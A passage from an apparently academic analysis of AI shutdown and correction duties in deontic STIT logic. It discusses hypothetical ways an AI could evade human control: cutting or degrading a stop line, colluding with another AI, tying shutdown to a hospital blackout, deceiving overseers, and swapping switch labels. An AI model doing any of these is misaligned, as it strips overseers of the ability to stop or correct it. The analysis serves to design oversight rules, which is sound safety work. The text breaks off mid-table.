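If engineers take away the AI's access to the line, its duty to refrain lapses, but the AI has not violated it. Similarly, someone with a duty not to read a colleague's letters does not violate that duty when the colleague locks them in a safe.

Von Wright held that a prohibition presupposes the general ability to do a kind of thing, and that an agent keeps this ability even while someone prevents it from acting. On his view, if a guard kept an AI from cutting the line for an hour, the AI would remain under the prohibition because it would still know how to cut cables. The formula ◇[AI dstit]LOSS instead concerns what the AI can do at one moment, so the duty to refrain lapses when the guard arrives and returns when the guard leaves.

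Since the duty can come and go, we have to be careful when we turn it into a standing rule. The obvious formula is □G′O[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]LOSS, which says that the AI has the duty now and at every later moment on every history. This implies that the AI will always have the power to disable the switch. If an engineer asked a program to design a system that makes the formula true, every correct design would leave people permanently dependent on the AI. The rule should apply only when the AI has the power:

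□G′(◇[AI dstit]LOSS → O[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]LOSS)

This repaired rule, which lets the duty to refrain lapse properly, is equivalent to □G′O¬[AI dstit]LOSS, the standing version of the plain prohibition that Belnap and Perloff wanted to replace. At moments when the AI has the power, the two duties coincide. At moments when it does not, the conditional is true because its first part is false, and the plain prohibition is true because no choice guarantees the loss.

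The AI cannot have a duty now to make sure that it refrains later, because no present choice can guarantee that. The AI refrains at the next moment only if there is another history through that moment on which it does not refrain. It cannot choose between these histories before they divide, so OX[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]LOSS is never true. In this logic, the AI therefore has no duty to keep its access so that it can refrain tomorrow.

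Training could nevertheless give it a goal of refraining. Suppose the designers award 1 point for each night on which the AI refrains from cutting the line, and deduct 100 points if it cuts. With access to the line, it has a 0.1% chance each night of misreading its instructions and cutting. The engineers now offer to remove its access. Compare this scoring with one that awards the point for every night without a cut, whether or not the AI could have cut:

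| Expected points per night | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Point for refraining | 0.899 | 0 |
| Point for not cutting | 0.899 | 1 |

An AI that maximises points for refraining would have a reason to keep its access. If it earned points separately for each switch, it would also have a reason to get access to more switches, so that it could leave those alone too. An AI that maximises points for not cutting would benefit from losing its access, because it could no longer make the mistake of cutting. So if designers turn the rule into a reward, they should base the reward on the plain prohibition.

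Refraining is still useful as evidence about an AI. If two AIs have never cut the line, but one has had access to it for 300 nights and the other has had none, only the first has shown what it does when it can cut the line. Its record suggests, with 95% confidence, that it cuts the line on fewer than about 1% of such nights, provided the nights are alike and independent. The other AI's record supports no such estimate, and neither does the perfect record of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's shielded agents. To get this evidence without the danger, overseers could give the AI access to a dummy line and count how often it leaves the line alone, without rewarding it for the count.

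## Whether the obligation can always be obeyed and can ever be broken

A rule can fail to guide an AI in two ways. If none of the AI's choices complies with it, the AI is at fault whatever it does, and if all of them comply, the AI can ignore it.

Let us say that a choice complies with Oφ if it guarantees φ, and violates Oφ otherwise. An AI that neglects the line then violates O KEEP even on a night when the line holds, because its choice did not ensure that. An obligation is satisfiable at a moment if at least one of the AI's choices complies with it, and non-trivial if at least one violates it:

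- Satisfiable: ◇[AI]φ
- Non-trivial: ◇¬[AI]φ

An obligation is vacuous if no available choice could violate it. The rule against taking away a present ability is always vacuous, because the AI can never take away a present ability.

### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Whether an obligation has to pass such tests to exist at all is an old question. A Roman legal maxim held that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and philosophers usually credit Kant with the principle that "ought" implies "can". They disagree about what "can" means here. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, collected ten readings from the literature and wrote each as a STIT formula. In the notation used here, they are:

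| Ought implies | If Oφ is true, then | Does this hold for every Oφ? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬O¬φ | Yes |
| Actual possibility | ◇φ | Yes |
| Ability | ◇[AI]φ | Yes |
| Violability | ◇¬φ | No |
| Refrainability | ◇[AI]¬[AI]φ | No |
| Opportunity | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | No |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[AI]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | No |
| Control | ◇[AI]φ ∧ ◇[AI]¬φ | No |
| Normatively can | O◇φ | Yes |
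| Normatively able | O◇[AI]φ | Yes |

Five of the readings always hold because O selects from choices that the AI has. If Oφ is true, at least one permitted choice guarantees φ, so the AI is able to see to φ, and φ is possible. These facts are the same on every history through the moment, so they also hold on every permitted history, which gives the two normative readings at the bottom of the table. The other five readings can fail because they require that φ could also be false.

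An obligation is satisfiable if the agent is able to bring about what it requires. Ability requires more than actual possibility, because the required outcome might be possible only with luck or somebody else's help. If a window can open but you are tied to a chair, you have no duty to open it.

Violability requires only that φ be false on some history, whoever or whatever makes it false. Van Berkel and Lyon give the example of a window that somebody ought to open but that a gust of wind may close. Refrainability requires that the agent be able to see to it that it does not see to φ. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, points out that this is equivalent to violability, though it seems stronger. With the Chellas operator, an agent that does not see to φ automatically sees to it that it does not see to φ, and some choice fails to guarantee φ exactly when φ is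 false on some history. Both conditions therefore amount to the test for non-triviality.

Control also requires a choice that guarantees that φ is false. An AI that can keep the line or neglect it, but cannot cut it, can violate O KEEP by neglecting the line. It cannot guarantee LOSS, because a neglected line may hold. Under the control reading, this AI therefore has no duty to maintain the line. That seems wrong, since most maintenance duties concern things that might survive neglect. Van Berkel and Lyon suggest that control may be too strong, and van Berkel adds that it excludes cases where an agent can contribute to a good outcome but not decide it, which is often the position of a group's members.

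Some of these readings entail others. Under what van Berkel and Lyon call the endorsement principle, anyone who accepts one reading must also accept those it entails. In van Berkel's ordering, control entails all the other readings except the two normative ones.

### How to treat settled truths

The operator O makes everything that is settled obligatory. In the example of the job at night, the electricity is on in all five histories, so O*power* is true, although the AI has no influence over the electricity. Even a tautology is obligatory, because it is true on every permitted history. All normal modal operators, which logicians define as truth throughout some set of possibilities, have this feature.

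We cannot simply add violability to the logic as an axiom. Let ⊤ be a tautology. O⊤ is true, so violability would imply ◇¬⊤, which would mean that a tautology could be false.

Van Berkel and Lyon avoid the contradiction by keeping the normal operator and defining two stricter kinds of obligation:

- Weak deliberative obligation: Oφ ∧ ◇¬φ
- Strong deliberative obligation: Oφ ∧ ◇[AI]¬φ

They then formulate the control reading for strong deliberative obligations and the other four contested readings for weak ones. Violability becomes true by definition, and they concede that this solution may seem ad hoc.

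In the thesis, van Berkel replaces the operator instead. Each moment has a collection of obligatory propositions, and a proposition does not belong to it merely because it is settled or follows from another member. The only general rule is that logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable. All ten readings can then serve as axioms. However, a duty to keep two lines working no longer implies a duty to keep the first one working. Van Berkel restores such inferences under certain conditions. For example, if φ cannot be true without ψ at this moment, and ψ is not settled, then a duty to φ implies a duty to ψ.

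The defined operators are enough for the rule about AI. We can keep O, with its simple picture of permitted choices, and add ◇¬φ or ◇[AI]¬φ when we want to say that an obligation is not vacuous.

### Why one prohibition can always be obeyed

The plain prohibition, O¬[AI dstit]LOSS, is satisfiable at every moment of every STIT model. Since [AI dstit]LOSS has the same truth value throughout a choice, a choice violates the prohibition exactly when [AI dstit]LOSS is true there. The proof is then short:

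1. Suppose that every choice of the AI violated the prohibition. Each choice would then guarantee LOSS.
2. The AI's choices together contain every history through the moment, so LOSS would be true on all of them. In other words, it would be settled.
3. The AI deliberatively sees to LOSS only if LOSS is false on at least one history. So no choice would violate the prohibition, which contradicts the assumption.

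The proof depends on the second half of the truth condition that Horty and Belnap gave in *The deliberative stit*, which requires that the result could have been otherwise. It does not use the internal structure of LOSS, so it also applies to the longer prohibition against guaranteeing ¬*stop* → LOSS, and to any other single prohibition of this form. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, advises readers who find a result in STIT theory puzzling to check whether it comes from the strong condition of independence of agents. This proof does not use independence, and the prohibition remains satisfiable in models without it.

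The proof also shows how to comply. If some choice of the AI leaves open a history on which people keep the ability, that choice complies. If there is no such choice, the loss is inevitable and every choice complies. But the AI may not know which of its choices comply. If it has to unplug one of two unlabelled cables and one of them is the stop line, unplugging the other complies, but the AI can only guess which one that is.

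With the Chellas operator, the prohibition O¬[AI]LOSS lacks this protection, because every choice violates it when the loss is inevitable. The two tests give the following results for three versions of the rule:

| What the AI ought to guarantee | Some choice complies | Some choice violates |
|---|---|---|
| ¬[AI dstit]LOSS | always | if the AI can guarantee LOSS and LOSS is not settled |
| ¬[AI]LOSS | if LOSS is not settled | if the AI can guarantee LOSS, even trivially |
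| KEEP | if the AI can guarantee KEEP | if KEEP is not settled |

This difference would matter to anyone monitoring an AI for violations. Suppose storms make the loss inevitable on 20 nights a year, and the AI cuts the line on one other night. A monitor that uses the Chellas operator reports at least 21 violations, but the AI caused the loss on only one night. The problem is worse for a company that wants O¬[AI]LOSS as a rule that is true at every moment. At least one choice must be permitted at each moment, so the rule is inconsistent with the possibility of such a storm.

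### When the prohibition can be broken

The tests for violability and control had different results for O KEEP when the AI could neglect the line but not cut it. They have the same result for the plain prohibition, because the AI's own choice fully determines whether it complies.

Violability requires that ¬[AI dstit]LOSS be false on some history, which means that ◇[AI dstit]LOSS is true. Refrainability is equivalent to violability. Control requires a choice that guarantees compliance, which the proof above supplies, and a choice that guarantees a violation. Any choice by which the AI deliberatively sees to LOSS is of the second kind, because [AI dstit]LOSS is true throughout it. The two readings that mention opportunity add only that compliance be possible or within the AI's ability, which is always the case. So all five contested readings reduce to one condition:

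◇[AI dstit]LOSS

The AI must be able to cause the loss, and the loss must not be inevitable. The weak and strong deliberative versions of the prohibition are therefore also equivalent. Both mean that the AI ought not to see to LOSS but could see to it, which is exactly the duty to refrain.

A contained AI has no choice that guarantees the loss, like the AI without access in the comparison of three AIs. If obligations require only ability, the contained AI can have the duty, though only vacuously. If obligations require violability, refrainability or control, it has no such duty.

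Van Berkel reports an argument by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo for the stricter view. Obligations are supposed to give agents reasons to act, but an obligation that is fulfilled whatever an agent does gives no reason to act one way rather than another. Von Wright similarly wrote that a command to open a window or keep it closed does not "'demand' anything at all".

That is a good argument about what moves an agent at a particular moment, but a rulebook has to work even when people are mistaken about what the agent can do at that moment. Engineers may believe that an AI is contained when it has found a way to do what is prohibited. If they hold that an obligation applies only if it can be broken, they will wrongly conclude that the prohibition doesn't apply to the AI. They can keep the prohibition in force without first establishing how good the containment is if they require only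 that obligations can be obeyed.

An automated check would also have to take a side. Lyon and van Berkel built a procedure for deontic STIT logic that answers a question with either a proof or a counter-model, so that people can inspect the reasons. They describe three uses for it:

- Duty checking works out which obligations an agent has, given certain facts and norms.
- Compliance checking determines whether a choice that the agent is considering would respect them.
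- Joint fulfilment checking determines whether the agent can fulfil all its duties together.

Their logic covers only single moments, so we would have to enter LOSS as a basic sentence, without its internal structure. For a contained AI, duty checking would then give different results for O and the deliberative obligations, but every choice would pass compliance checking in both cases.

### When two lines cannot both survive

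The AI can always obey a single prohibition, but it may be unable to obey several at once. Let *correct* mean that people change the AI's instructions, and let NOFIX be X¬◇[H]*correct*, which means that at the next moment H will be unable to correct the AI. Suppose the stop line and the correction line are separate, and a fault leaves enough power for only one. The AI then has to switch off the other.

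If the AI switches off the stop line, it guarantees LOSS, which was not settled, because the AI could have switched off the correction line instead. So it violates the prohibition on seeing to LOSS. Switching off the correction line violates the prohibition on seeing to NOFIX for the same reason. The AI can obey either prohibition, but no choice obeys both.

The two prohibitions therefore cannot both be true under the semantics used here. One excludes the first choice and the other excludes the second, but Rong and Ding's conditions on obligation require at least one permitted choice. The rule-maker has to give up at least one prohibition in this situation, and the logic does not determine which.

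Some philosophers would object that the AI has both duties and is in a dilemma. E. J. Lemmon accepted that people can face contradictory duties, which he called "a nasty fact about human life". He also thought that such dilemmas refute the principle that "ought" implies "can", since two conflicting duties combine into a duty to do the impossible. Van Berkel answers that the mistake is to combine them. All ten readings are compatible with dilemmas in a logic that does not automatically combine duties. One can then allow duties to combine only when the agent can fulfil them together.

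Van Berkel also considers a rule for dilemmas, under which an agent that cannot fulfil both of two duties ought to fulfil at least one, unless it will do so whatever it chooses. The rule adds nothing in the case of the two lines, because either choice complies with one prohibition. If the AI could also switch off both lines, the rule would forbid that.

Perhaps we could instead merge the prohibitions into one, so that the proof of satisfiability applies:

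O¬[AI dstit](LOSS ∨ NOFIX)

The AI can obey this because it is already settled that people will lose one ability or the other, and an agent does not deliberatively see to what is already settled. An AI that switches off the stop line sees to the loss of the stop line, but not to the loss of "the stop line or the correction line". This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the fault, not the AI, is responsible for people losing one of the two abilities. The AI is responsible for which one they lose.

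When the AI is able to keep both lines working, the merged prohibition does its job. The disjunction is then false on some history, so switching off either line violates the prohibition. But once one line has to go, it permits everything, including switching off both. We can repair this by adding prohibitions on worse losses. If people would rather keep the stop line than the correction line, three prohibitions are enough. When the AI can switch off either line or both, but cannot keep both, they give these results:

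| The AI ought not to guarantee | Stop line off | Correction line off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS ∨ NOFIX | complies | complies | complies |
| LOSS | violates | complies | violates |
| LOSS ∧ NOFIX | complies | complies | violates |

Switching off the correction line is the only choice that complies with all three. The prohibition on LOSS already rules out switching off both lines here, but the prohibition on losing both is still useful when the stop line is certain to fail and the AI could leave the correction line on.

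These three prohibitions never conflict, because the losses form a chain. Losing both lines entails losing the stop line, which entails losing at least one line. Any such chain of prohibitions can be obeyed as a whole:

1. If every loss in the chain is settled, the AI cannot deliberatively see to any of them, and every choice complies.
2. Otherwise, take the mildest loss that is not settled. It is false on some history, so the AI's choice on that history does not guarantee it.
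3. That choice does not guarantee any worse loss in the chain either, because guaranteeing the worse loss would guarantee the milder one.
4. Any milder losses are settled, so the AI does not deliberatively see to them. The choice therefore complies with every prohibition in the chain.

To extend the method to longer lists, a rule-maker can rank all combinations of losses from worst to mildest and, for each combination, forbid the AI to guarantee an outcome at least that bad. The ranking takes some effort, but unless somebody decides in advance what the AI should sacrifice first, the decision is left to the AI.

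### A rule that protects every ability

Could we avoid drawing up a list by protecting everything that people are able to do? The rule would then forbid the AI to take away any ability whatever. For every sentence φ:

O¬[AI dstit]X¬◇[H]φ

In the switch model, the AI violates this rule whether it cuts the line or keeps it. Cutting the line takes away the ability to stop the AI. To see why keeping it is also a violation, let *severed* mean that the line is in pieces. If the AI cuts the line, *severed* is settled at m3, and under the Chellas operator everyone is able to see to anything that is settled. If the AI keeps the line, H can press the switch or wait at m2, but neither severs the line. So by keeping the line, the AI guarantees that people will lack an "ability" to see to *severed* that they would have had if it had cut the line.

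The same argument applies to any choice that leaves a settled trace, such as an entry in a log. If some other choice would have left no entry, people would have been trivially able to see to its absence, and the AI takes that ability away by causing the entry. Every choice leaves at least one trace, namely the fact that the AI made it. So if the AI has two or more choices and the language can describe the choice it has just made, no choice complies with the rule.

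The obvious remedy is to count only deliberative abilities, ◇[H dstit]φ. If the line is already in pieces, nobody has a deliberative ability to see to that. With this change, people lack the deliberative ability to see to *severed* at both m2 and m3, so the AI does not take it away by keeping the line. The argument from traces fails, and the rule works as intended in the switch model. After a cut, only one history is left and people can't deliberatively see to anything, so keeping the line takes no deliberative ability away from them.

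But this success depends on people having no choices at m3. In the variant where they can push the dead button or leave it, they have a deliberative ability to see to it that somebody pushes a dead button. The AI takes this ability away by keeping the line, because the button then works.

We can construct such abilities for almost any situation by joining a trace to something that people can do. If people will be able to wave or not wave, then after the AI cuts the line, they are able to see to it that the AI has cut the line and somebody waves. They lack this ability after the AI keeps the line. Whenever people would have a real choice after each of at least two of the AI's options, every option deprives them of some deliberative ability. The rule is then impossible to obey, even though nothing that matters to anyone is at stake.

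So the rule has to name the abilities it protects, and it should describe them without mentioning what the AI has just done. For example, it should protect the ability to stop the AI, but not the ability to stop an AI that has just sent a report, because the AI could preserve that ability only by sending a report.

The rule must also define what counts as having each ability. For stopping the AI, the Chellas version ◇[H]*stop* is the better choice. If the rule required a deliberative ability, an AI could violate it by shutting itself down for good, even though people would have no reason to complain. They would lose the deliberative ability because they can't deliberatively stop an AI that has already stopped.

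For correcting the AI, the Chellas version is too weak. Suppose the AI is about to rewrite its own instructions and nobody can prevent it. The change is then settled, so people count as able to see to it, although they have no say in it. Here we should apply van Berkel and Lyon's notion of control to the overseers:

◇[H]*correct* ∧ ◇[H]¬*correct*

People have this ability only if they can see to it that the instructions change and can also see to it that they stay the same. So NOFIX should mean that people will lack this ability at the next moment. The arguments about the two lines still hold as long as people with a working correction line can also leave the instructions alone.

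A third ability worth naming is the ability to put the AI back under its duty after releasing it. If the AI can't preserve all three, there is a case for ranking the ability to stop it first, because people who can stop an AI may have time to repair the other two. If they can only correct it or restore its duty, they still depend on it to obey.

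## Which losses of human control the obligation misses

Even if a rule names the right abilities, an AI violates it only when its own choice guarantees that people will lose one of them. "Seeing to it" is arguably too narrow a condition. If an AI makes a loss very likely, or causes it together with another AI, its own choice may not guarantee the loss. If it persuades people not to use the stop switch, or hides which switch it is, they keep the ability in the sense of ◇[H]*stop*, but it is of little use to them. The plain prohibition, O¬[AI dstit]LOSS, covers none of these cases, and the possible repairs for each have drawbacks.

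### A loss that is only very likely

Suppose the AI can fit a faulty relay into the stop line. The relay works at random, on one night in a hundred. Fitting it leaves open 100 equally likely next moments, and H can stop the AI at only one of them. LOSS is false on the histories through that moment, so the AI does not guarantee the loss and therefore obeys the plain prohibition.

Belnap and Perloff accept that we seldom guarantee the outcomes we are said to see to. In *The Three Musketeers*, Aramis sees to it that Lord de Winter learns of Milady's crimes, but on their analysis he guarantees only that de Winter will very probably learn of them. They advise against building probability into the operator itself and put it in the sentence that follows. For the rule about AI, let LOSS(r) mean that the probability of LOSS, given the AI's present choice, is at least r:

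O¬[AI dstit]LOSS(r)

If r is 50%, fitting the relay violates this prohibition, provided that the AI had an option with a risk below 50%. So does neglecting a line that will probably fail without maintenance. The probability has to take the AI's choice into account. If we calculated it before the choice, it would be the same on every history, so the AI could not see to it, just as it cannot see to the loss of a present ability.

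Belnap and Perloff doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to something as large as the outcome of a whole moment. They would assign them to small, local events. The failure of a relay is such an event. But the probability of LOSS may also depend on whether an electrician decides to inspect the line that night, and it is less clear that a decision has an objective probability. Using the AI's own estimates would avoid this problem, but it would mean trusting an AI that may be overconfident.

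Small risks also add up. If the limit is 1% a night, an AI that takes a 0.9% risk every night never breaks the rule, but people have about a 96% chance of losing the switch within a year. Keeping the yearly risk below 1% would require a nightly limit of about 0.003%.

A threshold also stops constraining the AI when the risk is unavoidably above it. Suppose a storm creates a 2% risk of loss whatever the AI does. It is then settled that the risk is at least 1%, so the AI can fit the faulty relay without violating the 1% rule. Designers can add higher thresholds, such as 10% and 50%. These form a chain, because a risk of at least 50% is also at least 10%, so the AI can always obey all of them together. But a threshold at every number would be too strict. Whenever one choice carried more risk than another, some threshold would lie between them, so only the safest choice would comply, even if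 that meant guarding the line all night.

### Two AIs and two lines

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each control one of two redundant stop lines. H can stop the AIs as long as one line works.

| | B keeps its line | B cuts its line |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its line | KEEP | KEEP |
| A cuts its line | KEEP | LOSS |

If A and B both cut their lines at the same moment, people lose the switch. But A's choice to cut leaves open histories in which B keeps its line, so A does not guarantee the loss. The same is true of B, so both obey the plain prohibition.

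Together, A and B do guarantee the loss, and [{A, B} dstit]LOSS is true. Belnap and Perloff distinguish two senses in which a group can see to something. In the plain sense, the members' choices together guarantee the result. Adding members never changes this, so the group of A, B and an AI that sorts invoices also sees to the loss. In the strict sense, every member must also be essential, meaning that no smaller group within the group guarantees the result. Only the group of A and B sees to the loss in this sense.

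It seems best to write the prohibition in the plain sense and use the strict sense to find out who took part, since the strict sense leaves out the invoice sorter. Belnap and Perloff argue that the plain sense is usually what we want. In their example, a captain of musketeers advises four friends not to spend more than 6,000 livres on equipment. If Porthos spends more than that by himself, the other three are inessential, so the friends have not overspent in the strict sense, but they clearly have not followed the advice. In the same way, if A breaks into B's line and cuts both, a ban on strictly joint action would not apply to the pair.

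The joint prohibition still does not determine what A or B should do. It permits three of the four combinations, so A may cut if B does not, and B may cut if A does not. Designers cannot turn this into separate permissions, because if each may cut, independence makes it possible for both to cut with permission. They have to forbid at least one of the AIs from cutting at all, even to replace a worn cable while the other line works.

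Having the AIs take turns is a simpler fix. If A cuts its line first and B chooses at the next moment, B's cut guarantees the loss by itself, so the plain prohibition forbids it. A lock that lets only one AI work on the lines at a time would therefore close this gap, as long as each AI can tell whether the other line is working.

### Causing without guaranteeing

The obligation has the same gap when the other agent is a person. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who shoots Dan dead while Beth, a bystander, stands petrified with fear. Beth could have knocked Alice's arm aside, so Alice's choice did not guarantee Dan's death, and in standard STIT logic Alice did not see to it, though a jury would certainly find that she did. A guard who could have blocked the AI but watches it cut the stop line is in Beth's position. We saw that when H is able to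 secure KEEP, the AI is unable to see to LOSS, even if H does nothing.

Canavotto adds two tests for causes that lawyers use:

- By the but-for test, an action caused a result if, given what everyone else did, any alternative open to the agent would have avoided it.
- By the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), an action caused a result if it belongs to a set of actions that agents actually performed, that was enough for the result, and no smaller part of which was enough.

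Applied to the stop lines, the tests give these results for each AI that cuts:

| What happens | Does the AI alone guarantee the loss? | But-for cause? | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each cut one of two redundant lines | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI cuts the only line while the guard watches | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and B both cut the only line, in different places | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three AIs each cut one of three lines, and the switch needs two | No | No | Yes |

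In the last case, every AI can truthfully say that the other two cuts were enough. This is a valid excuse under the but-for test but not under the NESS test, because each cut was a necessary part of a pair that was enough for the loss. The but-for test, as Canavotto defines it, also depends on what other options an AI has. If A can neglect its line as well as keep or cut it, A's cut is no longer a but-for cause in the first case, since neglect might also have led to the loss.

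Both tests also count the guard's inaction as a cause. Canavotto therefore holds an agent responsible only if the result was to be expected from the action, meaning that it would have followed if nothing had interfered. This makes the AI responsible but not the guard, because people lose the switch if nothing interferes with the cut, but they do not lose it merely because a guard stands still.

This condition also excuses A and B in the case of the two redundant lines. If A cuts its line and nothing interferes, people still have B's line, and B does not interfere with A's cut by looking after its own line. By Canavotto's definitions, the pair is responsible for the loss, but neither AI is individually responsible. The designers could drop the condition when they judge AIs, but then an AI that stood by like the guard would share responsibility for somebody else's cut.

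If the AI were forbidden to be a cause of the loss, it might have no safe choice, because whether it is a cause depends on what others do at the same moment. Suppose A and B must each draw power from one of two circuits. If both use the same circuit, a fuse blows and the stop line goes dead. Whichever circuit A uses, B may use it too, and then A is a but-for cause of the loss. The plain prohibition, by contrast, always leaves a choice that complies. The causal tests are better suited to judging what AIs have done than to deciding what to require of them.

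### Getting people not to use the switch

An AI can also leave the switch working but get people not to use it. One method is what Belnap and Perloff call a forced choice. Cardinal Richelieu cannot guarantee that his prisoner, Monsieur Bonacieux, agrees to spy on his wife, because Bonacieux can refuse. But he can guarantee that Bonacieux either agrees or goes back to his cell. In general, an agent cannot see to it that another agent sees to a particular thing, but can see to it that the other agent sees to one of two things.

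Suppose an AI takes over a hospital's power supply, so that stopping the AI causes a blackout:

[AI dstit]X([H dstit]¬*stop* ∨ [H dstit](*stop* ∧ *blackout*))

H can still stop the AI, so KEEP is true and the AI has not violated the plain prohibition. But H has lost the more specific ability to stop the AI without a blackout, ◇[H](*stop* ∧ ¬*blackout*). Bonacieux has likewise lost the option of simply going home. A rule can protect the more specific ability by naming it, but then somebody has to list in advance which harms must not accompany stopping. The list cannot include every loss, because stopping an AI that does valuable work means losing that work, and no such AI could give people the ability to stop it without this loss.

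Persuasion, unlike a forced choice, need not remove any option. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, contrast the two in a story about John, who has back pain. A bot tells him that a drug will cure it without making him dependent, although the bot knows that the drug is addictive. John buys and takes the drug. When his wife Ann finds out that it is dangerous, she removes the pills from the closet. Both the bot and Ann influence what John does, but only Ann takes away an ability, namely his ability to take the pills.

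*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) describes influence by adding an operator for rational choice to STIT logic. The formula [H rstit]φ means that if H's choice is rational, meaning that it fits H's preferences, it guarantees φ. In the paper's example, two people take turns choosing from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person likes apples best and pears least. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still eat the pear but, if rational, will eat the banana. The first person has thus influenced the second to eat the banana. Lorini and Sartor note that one can also influence people by giving them new options, or by attaching rewards and punishments to existing ones.

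This is compatible with the law that nobody can guarantee another agent's choice, because the first person guarantees only a conditional, namely that the second will eat the banana if rational. With the AI and the switch, the formula is:

[AI dstit]X[H rstit]¬*stop*

In the switch model, H guarantees ¬*stop* by waiting. If something else, such as a power cut, might stop the AI, H's waiting does not guarantee ¬*stop*. We would then replace ¬*stop* with ¬[H dstit]*stop* to express that the AI influences H not to act.

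A ban on removing abilities does not cover this kind of influence. Suppose the AI has found out that its task is harmful. If it reports this, a rational H will press the switch, and if it reports that the task is safe, a rational H will wait. The line is intact either way, so LOSS is false on every history, but the AI that lies satisfies the influence formula. Conversely, if it is already settled that a rational H would not press the switch at the next moment, an AI that cuts the line removes an ability without influencing anyone's rational choice. We would therefore need to prohibit both the removal of abilities and this kind of influence.

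The AI can always obey a prohibition on influence, because this prohibition has the same form as the plain one. But it also covers honest influence. Suppose H is about to press the switch because of a false alarm. A rational H will wait if the AI truthfully explains the alarm and will press if the AI keeps silent, so the AI would have to keep silent.

Bonnet and colleagues' definitions suggest a narrower ban. In their terms, an AI persuades H of φ if it knowingly sees to it that H will believe φ, and it deceives H if it also believes that φ is false. A ban on deceiving people about the task would permit the truthful explanation. But it would also permit an AI to assure people that the task is safe when it has no idea whether this is true. Bonnet and colleagues classify this separately as smooth-talking, and the ban should cover it too. The ban would be harder to enforce than the plain prohibition,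 because an inspector who finds a false report must also establish what the AI believed when it wrote the report.

Influence also depends on what we count as rational. Bonnet and colleagues distinguish optimists, who choose the action with the best possible outcome, from pessimists, who choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. If an AI reports that its task could bring either great benefits or great harm, an optimist will let it run and a pessimist will stop it. Neither type represents an overseer who waits because the AI has flattered them or worn them out with false alarms.

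A rule against making it highly probable that nobody presses the switch might cover those cases, but it would also forbid an AI to be so useful and harmless that nobody wants to press it. Belnap and Perloff use a similar probability threshold in their example of the maid Kitty, whose provocative behaviour makes it highly probable, but not certain, that d'Artagnan seduces her.

### Not knowing which switch works

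Suppose a panel has three switches, one for the AI, one for the lights and one for the heating, and the AI swaps the labels. The overseers discover that somebody has moved the labels but don't know which switch is which, and they have time to press only one. They have a one in three chance of stopping the AI. Because one of their choices would stop it, ◇[H]*stop* is still true and the AI has not violated the plain prohibition.

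To describe what they have lost, we need an operator for knowledge. K_H φ means that φ is true on every history that H cannot tell apart from the actual one. Bonnet and colleagues distinguish what agents know before they choose from what they know once they take their own choice into account. Write K′_H φ for the latter. It means that φ is true on all those histories on which H performs the same action as now. This requires names for actions, such as "press the left switch", so that we can speak of the same action in situations that H cannot tell apart. Two formulas then come apart:

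- K_H ◇[H]*stop*: H knows that one of the switches will stop the AI.
- ◇K′_H *stop*: there is a switch that H knows will stop the AI.

After the swap, the first formula is true and the second is false. H cannot tell three arrangements apart, and each switch stops the AI in only one of them. Bonnet and colleagues assume that agents always know which actions are available to them. The overseers do know this, since they can see all three switches, but they do not know what each switch does.

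We can now define a loss of known ability and forbid the AI to see to it:

BLIND = X¬◇K′_H *stop*

O¬[AI dstit]BLIND

The AI violates this prohibition by swapping the labels. The new rule should supplement the plain prohibition, not replace it, because if the overseers already do not know which switch works and cannot find out in time, BLIND is settled, and the AI could cut the line without violating the new rule. The AI can always obey both rules together, because they form a chain in which LOSS entails BLIND. People who cannot stop the AI at all have no switch that they know will stop it.

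The new rule can require the AI to volunteer information. Suppose a prankster swapped the labels and the AI noticed. The overseers will know which switch to press only if the AI tells them. Silence is one of the AI's choices and guarantees BLIND, so the AI violates the prohibition by keeping quiet. That seems right for three switches, but an AI that manages a large system would have to pass on a lot of information.

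Treating the overseers as one agent also hides differences in what each of them knows. H counts as knowing where the stop switch is if the overseers would know this after pooling their knowledge, even if the only technician who remembers is at home asleep and the person at the panel has to guess.

### An AI that does not know what it is doing

The AI may be ignorant too. If it has to unplug one of two unlabelled cables and happens to pick the stop line, it sees to LOSS, but not knowingly. It would do so knowingly only if K′_AI [AI dstit]LOSS were true.

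*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) builds on Jan Broersen's distinction between causal responsibility (what an agent brings about), informational responsibility (what it knows) and motivational responsibility (what it intends). The AI that unplugs the wrong cable by accident is only causally responsible. If it knew which cable it was unplugging, it is also informationally responsible. If it also wanted to become unstoppable, it is motivationally responsible as well.

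Ramírez Abarca and Broersen would excuse an agent that did not know how to do what it ought to have done. If we build this excuse into the prohibition, so that it forbids only knowing removal, we get O¬K′_AI [AI dstit]LOSS. An AI could obey that rule by never looking at the wiring diagram. It seems better to keep the plain prohibition and consider ignorance when deciding what to do about a violation. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the AI could have looked at the diagram. An AI that could not have known needs better information, whereas one that knew what it was doing needs retraining or less access.

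### Shutdown instructability

The repairs so far add one prohibition at a time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead define what it takes for people to be in control of an AI's shutdown. In their model, the AI acts, a person either requests a shutdown or does not, and the AI acts again. The AI and any other AIs it has created then either shut down or keep running, and the result has some value for the person. An AI is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

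- Obedience: if the person requests a shutdown, the AI shuts down with probability 1. This has to hold even if we intervene to produce a request that the person would not have made.
- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the person requests a shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, shutting down has a higher expected value than letting the AI continue.
- Caution: shutting the AI down has an expected value of at least zero, where zero is a neutral result.

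Carey and Everitt prove that the expected value of such an AI's behaviour for the person is never below zero. The conditions cover most of the cases above, but they do not include the plain prohibition:

| What the AI does | Does it violate the plain prohibition? | Can it be shutdown instructable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a relay that works one night in a hundred | No | No, it is not obedient |
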